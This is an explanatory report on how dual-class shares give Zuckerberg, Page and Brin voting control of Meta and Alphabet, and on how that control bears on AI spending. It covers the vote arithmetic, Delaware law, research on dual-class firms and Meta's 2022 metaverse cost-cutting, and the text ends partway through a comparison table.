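# Founder Voting Control and AI Strategy at Meta and Alphabet

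## Who owns and who controls Meta and Alphabet

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Alphabet, the parent company of Google, are two of the largest developers of artificial intelligence. Both are publicly traded, but each company's founders hold more than half of the shareholder votes while owning a small part of the company. Mark Zuckerberg, who started Facebook in 2004, controls Meta and is still its chairman and chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google in 1998, control Alphabet together, although Sundar Pichai runs it as chief executive.

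Founder control matters for AI because a handful of companies decide how many billions of dollars to spend on data centres, which models to release and how much to test them first. At most large companies, investors who dislike such decisions can, as a last resort, vote out the directors. At Meta and Alphabet only the founders can do that. One view is that this protects cautious decisions that investors would otherwise punish, and another is that it removes the last outside check on a very few people. Both views depend on what shareholder votes actually decide.

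### Shares and votes

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and one vote at shareholder meetings. A company's charter, the founding document it files with a state (Delaware, for both Meta and Alphabet), can instead create several classes of shares with the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes. Lawyers call this a dual-class structure, even when there are three classes. Shares with more than one vote each are called super-voting shares.

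Meta currently has two classes of stock. Class A, which the public buys, carries one vote per share, and Class B carries ten. Alphabet has the same two classes and a Class C with no vote. Its Class A trades under the ticker GOOGL and its Class C under GOOG, while Class B does not trade. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C, so each year's stock awards spread ownership a little more widely without changing who holds the votes.

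Meta reported its share counts for 1 April 2026 in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sends to shareholders before its annual meeting. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, gives Alphabet's counts for 6 April, which match the rounded totals in Alphabet's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares (one vote) | 2,196.0 million | 5,823.7 million |
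| Class B shares (ten votes) | 342.4 million | 835.8 million |
| Class C shares (no vote) | none yet | 5,456.3 million |
| Total votes | 5,619.8 million | 14,181.5 million |
| Class B as a share of all shares | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Class B as a share of all votes | 60.9% | 58.9% |
| Founders' share of the votes | Zuckerberg 60.8% | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% |

Zuckerberg's position has barely changed since. On 1 October 2026, as CNA (2026) reported, he held about 341.2 million Class B shares and 1.2 million Class A shares, which gave him 60.6 per cent of the votes and 13.4 per cent of the ownership. A third filing, Meta's *Information Statement* (2026), published later that month, is consistent with those figures. It lists 315.8 million of his Class B shares as carrying 56.1 per cent of the votes, which implies a total of about 5.63 billion votes and a 60.6 per cent share for his whole holding.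 He holds almost all of his shares through trusts and holding companies over which he alone has voting power. The Class A shares he controlled in April belonged to a charity, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, so he could vote them but had no financial interest in them.

A footnote in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) is consistent with the total of 14.18 billion votes for Alphabet. It puts the last holding that the fund manager Vanguard reported as a single group, 493.8 million Class A shares, at about 3.5 per cent of the voting power, which matches that holding's share of 14.18 billion votes.

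No outside shareholder has close to the founders' voting power. BlackRock, the largest outside shareholder with a disclosed stake in either company, has 2.8 per cent of the votes at Meta and 2.5 per cent at Alphabet.

### How small a stake can carry a majority

Suppose that one person owns a fraction x of a company's voting shares, that all of these carry ten votes, and that everyone else owns one-vote shares. For every share in existence the person has 10x votes and the others have 1 − x. The person has a majority when

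10x > 1 − x, that is, 11x > 1, that is, x > 1/11.

One eleventh is about 9.1 per cent. Someone with a tenth of the voting shares can therefore outvote the other nine tenths.

Meta had 2,538.4 million shares in April 2026. To keep a majority of the votes, Zuckerberg needs Class B shares equal to more than an eleventh of that total, or 230.8 million. He has 341.8 million, about 111 million more. When he sells a Class B share it becomes a Class A share, so the total stays the same, and he could sell nearly a third of his holding before losing his majority. If he sold none, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares to other people, nearly half the current total, to bring him down to 50 per cent.

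The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and their share of the company's value. Zuckerberg has 60.6 per cent of the votes and 13.4 per cent of the value, a wedge of about 47 percentage points. The wedge measures how far a controlling holder is insulated from the cost of bad decisions. If Meta loses a billion dollars, about 13 per cent of the loss falls on Zuckerberg and 87 per cent on shareholders who could not have outvoted him. His loss would still be very large in absolute terms, so a wide wedge does not make a founder indifferent to the share price.

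Alphabet's non-voting shares lower the threshold further, because they add to the total number of shares but not to the votes. Alphabet has 6,659 million voting shares. A sole holder of the ten-vote shares could control the company with an eleventh of these, or 605 million, which is only 5 per cent of all Alphabet shares.

In practice, more than one person holds Alphabet's Class B shares, which makes control less secure than at Meta. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so they control Alphabet only while they vote the same way. Together they have 52.7 per cent of the votes, from about 747 million Class B shares, and they could sell roughly 70 million of these, less than a tenth, before falling below half. All fourteen directors and executive officers together have 54.3 per cent. The 747 million shares are 6.2 per cent of the company, but any Class C shares the founders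 own add to their ownership without adding votes, so vote counts alone do not give the exact gap between their voting power and their economic stake.

These percentages also understate the founders' share of the votes cast at a meeting, because some outside shareholders do not vote. Meta (2026) reported that 1,758 million Class A shares and nearly every Class B share were present or represented at its May 2026 meeting. That was only 80 per cent of Class A, so Zuckerberg's shares made up about 66 per cent of the votes represented. At Alphabet's June meeting, 91.3 per cent of all votes were represented, and Page and Brin held about 58 per cent of those if all their shares were included.

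### How the structures arose, and when Class B shares lose their votes

Both companies already had shares with unequal voting rights when they went public. Google listed in 2004 with one-vote shares for the public and ten-vote shares for its founders and other early holders, and Page and Brin defended the choice in a letter to future investors. Facebook listed in 2012 with the same ratio. Google later distributed non-voting Class C shares, and Alphabet took over Google's share classes when it became the parent company in 2015. Investors in both listings bought into companies that the founders already controlled, and lost no votes they had previously held.

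At both companies a Class B share turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it on the market, so the buyer does not get the extra votes. This rule strengthens the control of a founder who keeps his shares, because each Class B share that another early holder sells removes nine votes from the total and raises the percentage held by everyone who has not sold. A shareholder proposal summarised in Fortune's *Here's what happened at Facebook's annual shareholder meeting* (2015) put all Class B holders at about 74 per cent of the votes and Zuckerberg at 55 per cent, which left about 19 per cent with the other Class B holders. By April 2026 almost none of those other holders remained, and Zuckerberg held 99.8 per cent of Class B.

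The Alphabet founders' share of the vote has also risen slightly, from the 51.3 per cent that the Observer reported in 2023 to 52.7 per cent. Share buybacks contribute to this rise because each Class A share that Alphabet retires removes one outside vote. The company spent $45.7 billion on buybacks in 2025.

Inheritance is less clear-cut than sale, because a charter can let holders pass Class B shares to certain people or entities, such as family trusts, without conversion. Many investors want a sunset clause, which turns super-voting shares into ordinary ones after a set time or event. Meta has no such clause tied to Zuckerberg's death or departure. In 2026 a committee of its directors proposed one that would be triggered by his death, disability, departure or a large reduction in his stake, but according to CNA he indicated that he would not support it. When his time at the company ends,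 his voting control could therefore pass to whoever the charter allows to receive the shares.

### What a voting majority decides

Shareholders of a Delaware company elect its directors and vote on a short list of other matters. They approve charter changes and a merger or sale of the company, but only after the board proposes them. They also vote on the auditor, certain employee share plans and, in an advisory ballot, executive pay. They vote on proposals from other shareholders too, most of which are requests that the board may decline even if they pass.

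The election of directors matters most, and at Alphabet a majority controls it completely. All ten directors stand for election every year. Class A and Class B shareholders vote together, and each nominee needs a majority of the voting power present. Alphabet does not allow cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate so that a sizeable minority can win a seat. Holders of 50 per cent of the votes plus one can therefore fill all ten seats. A majority can also remove a director at any time, with or without cause. Page and Brin make up a quorum by themselves, because a meeting needs only a majority of the voting power to be present.

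Under Delaware law, a shareholder with enough votes to elect the board alone is a controlling shareholder and owes duties to the other shareholders. Zuckerberg is clearly one, and Page and Brin fit the description as a pair. Meta counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent, based on their ties to the company and its management, but each of them needs Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board.

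Charter changes can happen faster than elections, as Meta showed in October 2026. On the recommendation of a special committee of directors, its board approved a charter amendment to create non-voting shares. On 20 October, seven holding companies belonging to Zuckerberg, which together held 56.1 per cent of the votes, approved it by written consent. The law required no other shareholder approval, and Meta held no meeting. It told its other shareholders about the approval and said it was not asking for their votes.

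### What stays with the board and the managers

Unless the charter provides otherwise, the board of a Delaware company has authority over all other decisions and delegates most of them to managers. These decisions include budgets, hiring, product launches and the release of AI models. They also include most acquisitions, because the shareholders of a company that buys a smaller one for cash do not normally vote on the purchase.

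Meta expected capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Alphabet's had risen by 74 per cent in 2025, to $91.4 billion. Neither company's capital budget was on its 2026 ballot, which had twelve items at Meta in May and fourteen at Alphabet in June. AI appeared on both ballots only in shareholder proposals. At Meta, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked for a report on the data that the company uses to train its models. At Alphabet, shareholders asked for reports on training data, AI-generated misinformation and water use, and for a line about AI in the charter of the board's audit committee. Even if all of these proposals had passed, they would not have changed either company's spending plans or release dates.

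Meta's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote in the proxy statement that the board had overseen the company's AI strategy, including spending on talent, the development of frontier models and the expansion of infrastructure.

Courts also leave these decisions alone, under the business judgment rule. When a shareholder sues over a business decision, the judge presumes that the directors acted in good faith, informed themselves adequately and had no personal stake in the outcome. The shareholder must present facts that rebut this presumption, for instance that most of the directors stood to profit, or that they approved a deal with gross disregard for information they could easily have had. Otherwise, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise, and it stands if some rational business purpose could explain it, even if the company lost its entire investment. The usual justification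 is that judges are poor at second-guessing business risks with hindsight, and that directors who feared liability for every failure would take too few risks.

A company does not lose this protection merely because it has a controlling shareholder. If Zuckerberg presses for $140 billion of AI spending and the returns disappoint, he loses in proportion to his shares, as everyone else does, and receives nothing that the others do not. A court would probably find no conflict of interest to examine. But if the founder gets something different from the other shareholders, as he may when a company rewrites the rights of its shares, the stricter test of entire fairness can apply. The defendants may then have to justify both the process and the price.

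Alphabet's rules make a similar distinction between deals with a founder and other transactions. Alphabet licenses hangar space at Moffett Airfield to an airship company owned by an entity affiliated with Brin, and charged it about $8.4 million between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Because a founder was on the other side of the deal, the board's audit committee compared the terms with market rates. The $91.4 billion of capital expenditure did not require this review because no founder was a counterparty.

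### What control changes

Shareholders do not vote on AI budgets at any large American technology company, whatever its share classes. Microsoft gives every share one vote, and the Observer noted that its largest shareholder in 2023, Vanguard, held 8.2 per cent. Microsoft's investors have no more formal say over data centres than Meta's, but they can nominate rival directors and campaign for them. The sitting directors know this, so a complaint from a few large funds can have an effect long before a vote.

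Alphabet's bylaws also allow shareholders to nominate board candidates, but a challenger who won every vote not held by Page and Brin would get only 47.3 per cent. At Meta, the most a challenger could get is 39.4 per cent. Founder control therefore affects AI strategy mainly by removing the threat that investors will replace the directors. Zuckerberg orders or delays the release of a model as chief executive, and a chief executive with no shares could do the same. His votes secure his job because only the board can dismiss him, and he can replace the board. At Alphabet, Page and Brin could install a board that would dismiss Pichai, and nobody else could install one against their wishes.

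Zuckerberg's votes also give him a narrower power, a veto over how Meta pays for AI. In 2026 he made it known that he would not support a large sale of new shares that reduced his voting control. Meta planned to issue non-voting shares because of both that refusal and the size of its AI bills.

The effect of the missing threat is harder to establish. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the June vote without Class B, assuming that every Class B share backed the board. All ten directors would still have won. The board's chair, John Hennessy, would have had the lowest support, at 53.8 per cent instead of the official 85 per cent. Alphabet's net income had grown by 32 per cent in the previous year, and outside shareholders evidently did not want to remove the board over AI spending or anything else. But there were only ten candidates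 for the ten seats. Few investors will pay for a rival slate that Class B votes would defeat, so the uncontested election is weak evidence of how these directors would fare against real opponents.

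## Arguments and studies for and against founder control

Defenders of founder control say that outside shareholders benefit from being unable to replace the directors. They argue that markets misjudge projects that take years to pay off, and that founders know things about these projects that investors cannot check. They conclude that investors with the power to dismiss the founder or sell the company would do so too early. Critics answer that a founder with a small stake bears little of the loss from a bad project, enjoys personal benefits that nobody else shares, and stays in charge even when his judgment fails. Financial economists have tested parts of both arguments on hundreds of companies, but few of these resemble Meta or Alphabet.

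### Long projects and impatient markets

Page and Brin argued for founder control in Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, addressed to prospective investors in its initial public offering (IPO). Writing for both, Page complained that outside pressure too often leads companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He said Google would not forecast its earnings and would fund risky projects, such as one with a 10 per cent chance of earning a billion dollars. Shares with ten votes each would protect this approach by making it harder for outsiders to take over or influence the company. Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, would together hold only 37.6 per cent of the votes at the listing, but Page expected their control to grow as other holders sold.

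A 10 per cent chance of $1 billion is worth $100 million on average, before any allowance for risk or delay. An investor who accepted Google's estimate would have no obvious reason to object to spending $50 million on the project. But an investor who put the chance at 2 per cent would value it at $20 million and want to stop it. The first premise therefore depends heavily on the second. Even patient investors would reject the project if they thought its chances were much lower than the founder did.

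Investors' impatience may itself do some harm. An investor who thinks the market undervalues a ten-year project may have to wait ten years to be proved right, so trading to correct the price is expensive. The accounting scholar Brian Bushee found that companies owned largely by fast-trading institutions put more weight on near-term earnings. By contrast, Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues, in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), followed companies for five years after hedge funds intervened in them and found none of the later decline in operating performance that would be expected if the funds were sacrificing long-term results.

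The horizons Google described were also fairly short. Page wrote that the company usually expected some benefit from a project within a year or two and tried to look three to five years ahead. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, which again defended the founders' control, he gave the example of Android. Google took more than three years to ship the first Android phone and another three to reach a critical mass of users. Companies without controlling founders also develop drugs and aircraft over periods longer than six years.

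Page compared Google with the New York Times, the Washington Post and Dow Jones, whose dual-class structures he credited with protecting serious journalism from swings in quarterly results. Three years later the family that controlled Dow Jones agreed to sell it to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. Super-voting shares can block a sale only if the controlling holder opposes it.

### What a founder cannot show to investors

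In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Goshen and Hamdani gave the fullest account of why founders and investors disagree. They began by asking why a founder would keep a controlling stake, with most of her wealth tied up in one company and no easy way to sell, when she could instead sell most of her shares, spread the money across many investments and work for a salary.

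Goshen and Hamdani proposed that founders want control so that they can carry out a plan in the way they think best, even over investors' objections. Earlier explanations usually held that controlling shareholders use their position to take value from other investors. A more favorable version held that they take a modest amount as payment for supervising the managers, and that investors should tolerate it. Goshen and Hamdani thought that neither explained why so many companies have controlling shareholders in countries such as the United States, where the law protects small investors fairly well.

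They call the founder's belief in the plan "idiosyncratic vision." By definition, outsiders cannot observe or verify part of the idea, and the founder expects the plan to earn a financial return above the market's, which all shareholders will share in proportion to their holdings. The idea need not be an invention. Someone who opens a shoe shop on a street with ten others, convinced that she can do better, has an idiosyncratic vision. Ability that investors can see and value for themselves does not count, because they would pay for it without giving up control.

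A founder may be unable to share what she knows because a competitor would copy it, or she may have nothing to show except a conviction based on experience and intuition. Two people with the same facts can still disagree about an uncertain future, and closer monitoring does not settle such disputes. A contract does not settle them either, because nobody can list every possible setback in advance, and a court may be unable to verify whether one has happened.

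If a product is a year late and the founder asks for more money, investors cannot tell whether she had bad luck, managed the work badly, or knows the project is doomed and wants to keep her job. They want the power to close the project, she wants the power to continue it, and whoever has control will decide.

This explains why honest founders value control, but it does not establish that their plans are usually good. Goshen and Hamdani said their argument did not depend on the success rate, only on the premise that many entrepreneurs have such visions and some succeed. An outside shareholder deciding whether founder control is a good bargain does need to know that rate, because gains from the successes have to cover losses on the projects that investors would have been right to stop.

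### Founders whom investors stopped

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company. They wanted to start selling cars at once, while he wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the firm down. At his second, the Henry Ford Company, he resisted the same pressure and investors replaced him. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the most successful businesses in history.

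However, the investors who pushed Ford out of his second firm did well too. Under his replacement, Henry Leland, the firm became Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledged this and said the story was meant only to illustrate how much founders value control.

They also cited Steve Jobs, who lost a dispute over strategy with Apple's chief executive in 1985 and left when the board sided against him. Jobs returned in 1997 and rebuilt Apple without any super-voting shares. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argued that celebrated chief executives have significant power over their boards that does not come from formal influence over the choice of directors. If that is right, Zuckerberg would have had much of his current freedom with ordinary shares while he was successful, and the ten-vote shares would matter most after he had lost investors'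 confidence.

Zuckerberg told Facebook staff in July 2019 that without voting control he would "for sure" have been fired at several points. He was answering an employee who had asked how he balanced his financial responsibility to shareholders with his moral responsibility to society. *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings* (Newton, 2019) contains a transcript of the recording.

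His first example was Yahoo's offer of a billion dollars for Facebook in 2006, when Facebook had 10 million users and its rival Myspace had 100 million and was growing faster. He turned the offer down, the board was "super upset", and by his account almost the whole management team left. Facebook later became worth far more than Yahoo had offered. The story closely fits Goshen and Hamdani's theory, because he believed in two unreleased features, open registration and the News Feed, but could not convince experienced people that they would work.

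But Facebook was a private company in 2006 and did not set up its two classes of shares until 2009, so the structure Zuckerberg now has was not what protected him from his venture investors. The episode is evidence that a founder's control over a start-up can be valuable, but it is much weaker evidence about permanent control of a large public company.

In his second example, Facebook was a public company. It changed its feed because its research had linked passive viewing to lower well-being than interaction with friends, and one change removed 50 million hours of viral video watching a day. He said the company lost $100 billion of market value in a day after its next earnings report, for that "and a number of other reasons". He was less certain what would have happened to him in this case without control: "I don't know. maybe I would've been fired". He was defending his own position to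 his own staff, and nobody can test how either case would have turned out under a different share structure.

### The structure that the theory favours

Defenders of dual-class shares often cite Goshen and Hamdani, although the two preferred a different arrangement. They compared three kinds of public company. Where many small investors own the shares, managers cannot easily pursue an unpopular plan because shareholders can remove them. A founder who owns most of an ordinary one-vote company can pursue it freely, but she risks her own money. A dual-class founder has the same freedom with less of her own money at stake. They rated the risk to investors in dual-class companies as high, both from bad management and from a founder taking value for herself, and thought this was why few companies used the structure.

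They also opposed later changes that let a controlling shareholder keep her power while reducing her stake. They wanted courts to examine such changes, and criticised Delaware decisions which held that the entire fairness test did not apply because the new rules were legally the same for every shareholder. The leading theory in favour of founder control therefore supports leaving the founder free to choose projects, but gives much less support to changing share rights to preserve that freedom.

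### Small stakes and private benefits

Critics start from the wedge between a founder's voting power and ownership stake, and from what economists call private benefits of control, which go to a controlling shareholder but not to the others. Some are financial, such as selling something to the company at an inflated price or putting relatives on the payroll. Others are personal, such as fame, political influence or the satisfaction of having built something first.

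Let a founder own a fraction s of the company, and suppose that a project will lose the company L dollars but is worth b dollars to him personally. He gains from going ahead when

b > s × L, that is, when L < b / s.

A founder who owned the whole company would accept a loss of up to $1 billion for a personal benefit worth $1 billion to him. Zuckerberg owns about 13.4 per cent of Meta, so for the same benefit he could accept a loss of up to about $7.5 billion, of which the other shareholders would bear $6.5 billion. With a 5 per cent stake, the limit would be $20 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can observe how much a founder values being first, but they show that the incentive gets worse as the stake shrinks, and gets worse faster at low stakes.

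*Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), a legal essay, warned that a founder-CEO may pursue a costly and fanciful vision that increases his personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. It also warned that hedge funds have strong incentives to take high risks because their managers are paid largely out of investment returns. Giving investors more power would therefore not necessarily make a company cautious.

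Courts and boards can police a founder's financial benefits because these require a contract with the founder. They have no similar way to police personal benefits, because the business judgment rule normally protects a founder who overspends on a technology in order to be remembered for it. Even the founder may not know how far ambition has affected his forecast, and outsiders may be unable to tell an idiosyncratic vision from an expensive personal ambition until the results come in.

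Some evidence suggests that private benefits of control are substantial where the law is weak. In *Private Benefits of Control*, Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004) studied the premium that buyers pay for a controlling block over the price of ordinary shares, reasoning that it reflects what control is worth to its owner alone. Premiums were lower in countries that protect minority shareholders better. But a buyer with an idiosyncratic vision would also pay extra for control, so the premium does not measure only what controllers take from others.

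### Control that outlasts good judgment

A manager is entrenched when nobody can remove him even if the company would do better without him. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) criticized permanent entrenchment. They were willing to assume that a dual-class structure is efficient when a company lists, because the founder is the best person to run it, but they argued that this advantage tends to shrink over time while the structure's costs tend to grow.

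The advantage of founder control shrinks as markets and technologies change, because the founder's skills may no longer suit the company. Founders also age, and may hand control to heirs whom investors never chose. The costs grow because founders often sell shares to diversify, so they bear less of any loss but keep a majority of the votes through their ten-vote shares.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also explained why founders do not fix the problem themselves. If converting to one vote per share would raise the company's value by G dollars, the founder would receive only s × G of that gain and would lose all his private benefits, b. He would refuse whenever b > s × G, the same inequality as before. For Zuckerberg, a private benefit of $1 billion would be enough to make him reject a change worth up to about $7.5 billion to Meta's shareholders as a whole. Investors could therefore infer very little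 from his refusal about whether the structure was still good for the company.

Goshen and Hamdani's defence does not really answer this. A founder who could be dismissed after one bad year could not carry out a plan that needs more time, but that supports protection only for roughly as long as the plan takes. It gives no reason why control should continue through later plans, whatever the result of the first.

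### What the studies found

Page told Google's first investors that academic studies disagreed about whether dual-class structures lowered share prices. The best-known studies since then have mostly found that outside shareholders do worse when the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership stake is wider, although newly listed companies are a partial exception.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Because insiders' voting power and ownership differ at these companies, they could estimate the effect of each separately. Company value, measured as market value relative to the value of assets, rose with insiders' share of ownership and fell with their share of the votes. Weaker or stronger companies may be more likely to choose a dual-class structure, so they also used characteristics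 that predict dual-class status but should not affect value directly, such as whether a company carried a person's name. These estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

Stijn Claessens and colleagues found a similar result earlier in East Asia. In *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (2002), they reported that companies' market value relative to book value rose with the largest shareholder's ownership and fell as the gap between that shareholder's votes and ownership widened. East Asian business groups differ in many ways from American technology companies, so the similarity makes it less likely that the American pattern is peculiar to one market.

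In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied how these companies lose shareholder value. As the wedge between insiders' voting rights and their economic stake widened, chief executives received higher pay, and companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. A dollar of company cash was worth less to outside investors, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it. Capital expenditure also added less to shareholder value. This last finding is the most relevant to AI, where the disputed decisions are about data centres and chips, but it is an average over ordinary investment programmes in the 1990s and early 2000s.

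In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. The dual-class companies were worth more on average when they listed, but this premium typically disappeared within a decade. The decline fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument. The initial premium gives some support to founder control, since investors were apparently willing to pay more for young companies that had it. Google listed 22 years ago and Facebook 14 years ago, so both are past the age at which the premium typically disappeared.

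In *How Do Family Ownership, Control and Management Affect Firm Value?* (2006), Belen Villalonga and Raphael Amit found that family ownership of Fortune 500 companies created value for all shareholders only when the founder was still active as chief executive, or as chairman with a hired chief executive. Meta meets that condition, but Alphabet does not. However, founders tend to stay while their companies are doing well, so their presence may partly result from success.

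The evidence on innovation is more favourable to founder control, but less settled. In *Dual-Class Share Structure and Innovation* (2023), Lindsay Baran, Arno Forst and Tony Via found that disproportionate insider control was associated with more innovation, measured by patents, but that the advantage faded with time after listing. In *Law, Finance and Innovation* (2013), Filippo Belloc found that countries with stronger shareholder protection had larger stock markets but less innovative activity. By contrast, in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2009), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that institutional ownership was associated with more innovation, and that the link was stronger at companies whose chief executives had less protection from takeovers. Patents are also an imperfect measure of AI innovation, because companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret and publish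 others freely.

### Why the averages fit Meta and Alphabet poorly

Reena Aggarwal, Ofer Eldar, Yael Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, found that founders with more bargaining power obtained a larger wedge between their voting and economic rights. They concluded that founder control had grown partly because private capital had become more available. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) gives a similar history. Listings once raised money and diluted the founder, but venture capital now pays for so much early growth that a listing often serves to let venture investors cash out. Google's success in 2004 showed other founders that the market would accept ten-vote shares.

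A founder with an exceptional business can therefore demand an unusual degree of control. If such companies do well, a simple comparison will make the share structure look responsible for success that came from the business. This is a good reason to doubt the premium at listing, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding that the premium later disappears. Good matching and statistical controls reduce the problem, but they can only adjust for what researchers can measure, and Goshen and Hamdani's theory concerns qualities that outsiders cannot measure.

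Meta and Alphabet are also companies that succeeded under founder control. Goshen and Hamdani grouped them with Groupon and Zynga, two other prominent technology companies with dual-class shares, which both went public in late 2011 and had lost most of their market value by the end of 2012. Judging founder control by the largest companies in 2026 leaves out founders whose visions failed. The anecdotes about Ford and Yahoo have the same weakness, because few people tell stories about founders whose investors stopped them from making a mistake.

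Meta and Alphabet also fall outside the range of much of the data. In Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's sample, insiders owned about 40 per cent of the company on average and held about 60 per cent of the votes, a wedge of 20 percentage points, while Zuckerberg's wedge is 47 points. That sample and the one Masulis, Wang and Xie used both ended before Google listed. These studies understate the risk at Meta if the harm grows steadily with the wedge, but overstate it if a founder's exceptional ability outweighs the harm. Two companies are too few to decide the question statistically, and regressions that count each company equally barely reflect that these two are worth more than all the small dual-class companies combined.

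The largest gap is that the studies measure only what happens to shareholders, through share prices, acquisition returns and the value of cash. These measures omit harm to other people unless the company eventually pays for it through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Page also defended founder control on non-financial grounds, writing in his letter that Google had "a responsibility to the world" and that the dual-class structure helped to ensure that Google met it. He believed that shareholders would benefit too. Goshen and Hamdani's theory covers only plans that the founder expects to be unusually profitable, so it does not apply to a founder who accepts a permanent loss to protect the public.

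If Zuckerberg's account of Facebook's feed changes is right, for example, a study of share prices would count part of that $100 billion fall as a cost of founder control but would not measure any improvement in users' well-being. The same study would count a profitable product that injured people as a success.

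## Meta's spending on superintelligence and its investors' objections

Meta's own record is better evidence of how a voting majority affects a particular decision than averages over hundreds of companies, which cannot show this. Investors have objected loudly to two of Zuckerberg's projects, the metaverse in 2022 and AI several times since 2024. He cut costs within weeks when the stock collapsed in 2022, but since 2024 he has kept raising AI spending despite repeated falls in the share price.

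### The revolt over the metaverse

Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021, after the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that Zuckerberg wanted people to enter through headsets. Meta (2023) reported that Reality Labs, the division that builds it, had operating losses of $10.2 billion in 2021 and $13.7 billion in 2022. Advertising paid for these losses, and in the second quarter of 2022 Meta's revenue fell year on year for the first time since it went public. By 24 October 2022 its shares had fallen more than 60 per cent since January.

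On that day Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and the board. Botros (2022), in *Less metaverse and more layoffs*, put Altimeter's holding at 2.5 million shares. Those shares were about 0.1 per cent of the company and were worth a little over $300 million at the time.

Gerstner wrote that Meta's shares had fallen 55 per cent in 18 months, against an average of 19 per cent for other large technology companies. The share price had dropped from 23 times annual earnings to 12, according to the extracts in The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor To Meta* (2022). With no change in earnings, that drop would have cut the price by 48 per cent, so most of the fall came from lower expectations of Meta's future rather than lower current profits. Rising interest rates had hurt most technology shares that year, but Meta was trading at less than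 half the average multiple of earnings of its peers.

He proposed cutting staff costs by at least 20 per cent, capital expenditure from $30 billion to $25 billion a year, and metaverse spending to no more than $5 billion a year. Together, these cuts would save about $20 billion and double Meta's annual free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. He called a metaverse investment of more than $100 billion in an unknown future "super-sized and terrifying".

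Gerstner thought Meta's increased AI investment was well timed and wanted it to continue, because AI was already improving the company's apps and advertising. He also wrote that Altimeter had no demands, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* (2022). Altimeter could not threaten the directors' seats, so it could only try to persuade Zuckerberg.

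At first it did not seem to have worked. Two days later Meta forecast expenses of $96 billion to $101 billion for 2023, up from $85 billion to $87 billion in 2022, according to Silicon UK's *Meta Shares Plummet Over Costs, Weak Forecast* (2022). It also expected Reality Labs' losses to grow significantly. Zuckerberg acknowledged to analysts that many people might disagree with the investment, but said it would be a mistake not to focus on it (Search Engine Journal, 2022). The shares fell 22 per cent the next day and reached a closing low of $88.91 on 3 November.

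On 9 November Zuckerberg announced that Meta would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13 per cent of its staff. In February 2023 he declared a "Year of Efficiency". Meta cancelled several data-centre projects, lowered its 2023 expense forecast to between $89 billion and $95 billion, and added $40 billion to its share buyback budget. The share price jumped by more than 20 per cent (Wagner, 2023, *Meta's after-hours stock price rockets*).

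### Whether the share price moved Zuckerberg

The timing suggests that it did. On 26 October Meta still planned to keep its headcount roughly level until the end of 2023, according to XR Today's *Meta Faces Restructure amid Q3 Profit, Stock Losses*. Two weeks later, after the share price had fallen 22 per cent, Zuckerberg cut an eighth of the staff. He told employees in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees* (2022) that the changes would lead to "a more efficient cost structure than we outlined to investors recently".

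But Zuckerberg had reasons to cut costs besides the share price. In the same message he said he had increased investment because he expected the pandemic surge in online commerce to last, and that he had been wrong. Meta's profit fell 41 per cent in 2022, which would have been a reason to do so even if he had owned every share. Gerstner's letter probably had less influence than its timing suggests, because Meta was reportedly already considering layoffs when he published it, as Botros noted.

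A falling share price can put pressure on a founder even when shareholders cannot outvote him. Zuckerberg's fortune shrank by more than $70 billion in the year after Facebook renamed itself Meta. Meta also pays its employees partly in shares, at a cost of $12 billion in 2022. If the price halves, the company must either give them twice as many shares or let their pay fall, which makes it easier for rivals to hire them. However, Meta did not need to sell shares to pay its bills. It spent $27.9 billion buying back shares in 2022 and ended the year with $40.7 billion in cash and securities and $9.9 billion of long-term debt.

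What he cut, and what he kept, is more informative than the timing. Gerstner's proposals compare with Meta's later results as follows.

| | Altimeter's proposal | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Cut costs by at least 20% | 11,000 layoffs in November 2022 and 10,000 more announced in March 2023 |
| Capital expenditure | From about $30 billion to $25 billion a year | $32.0 billion in 2022, $28.1 billion in 2023 |
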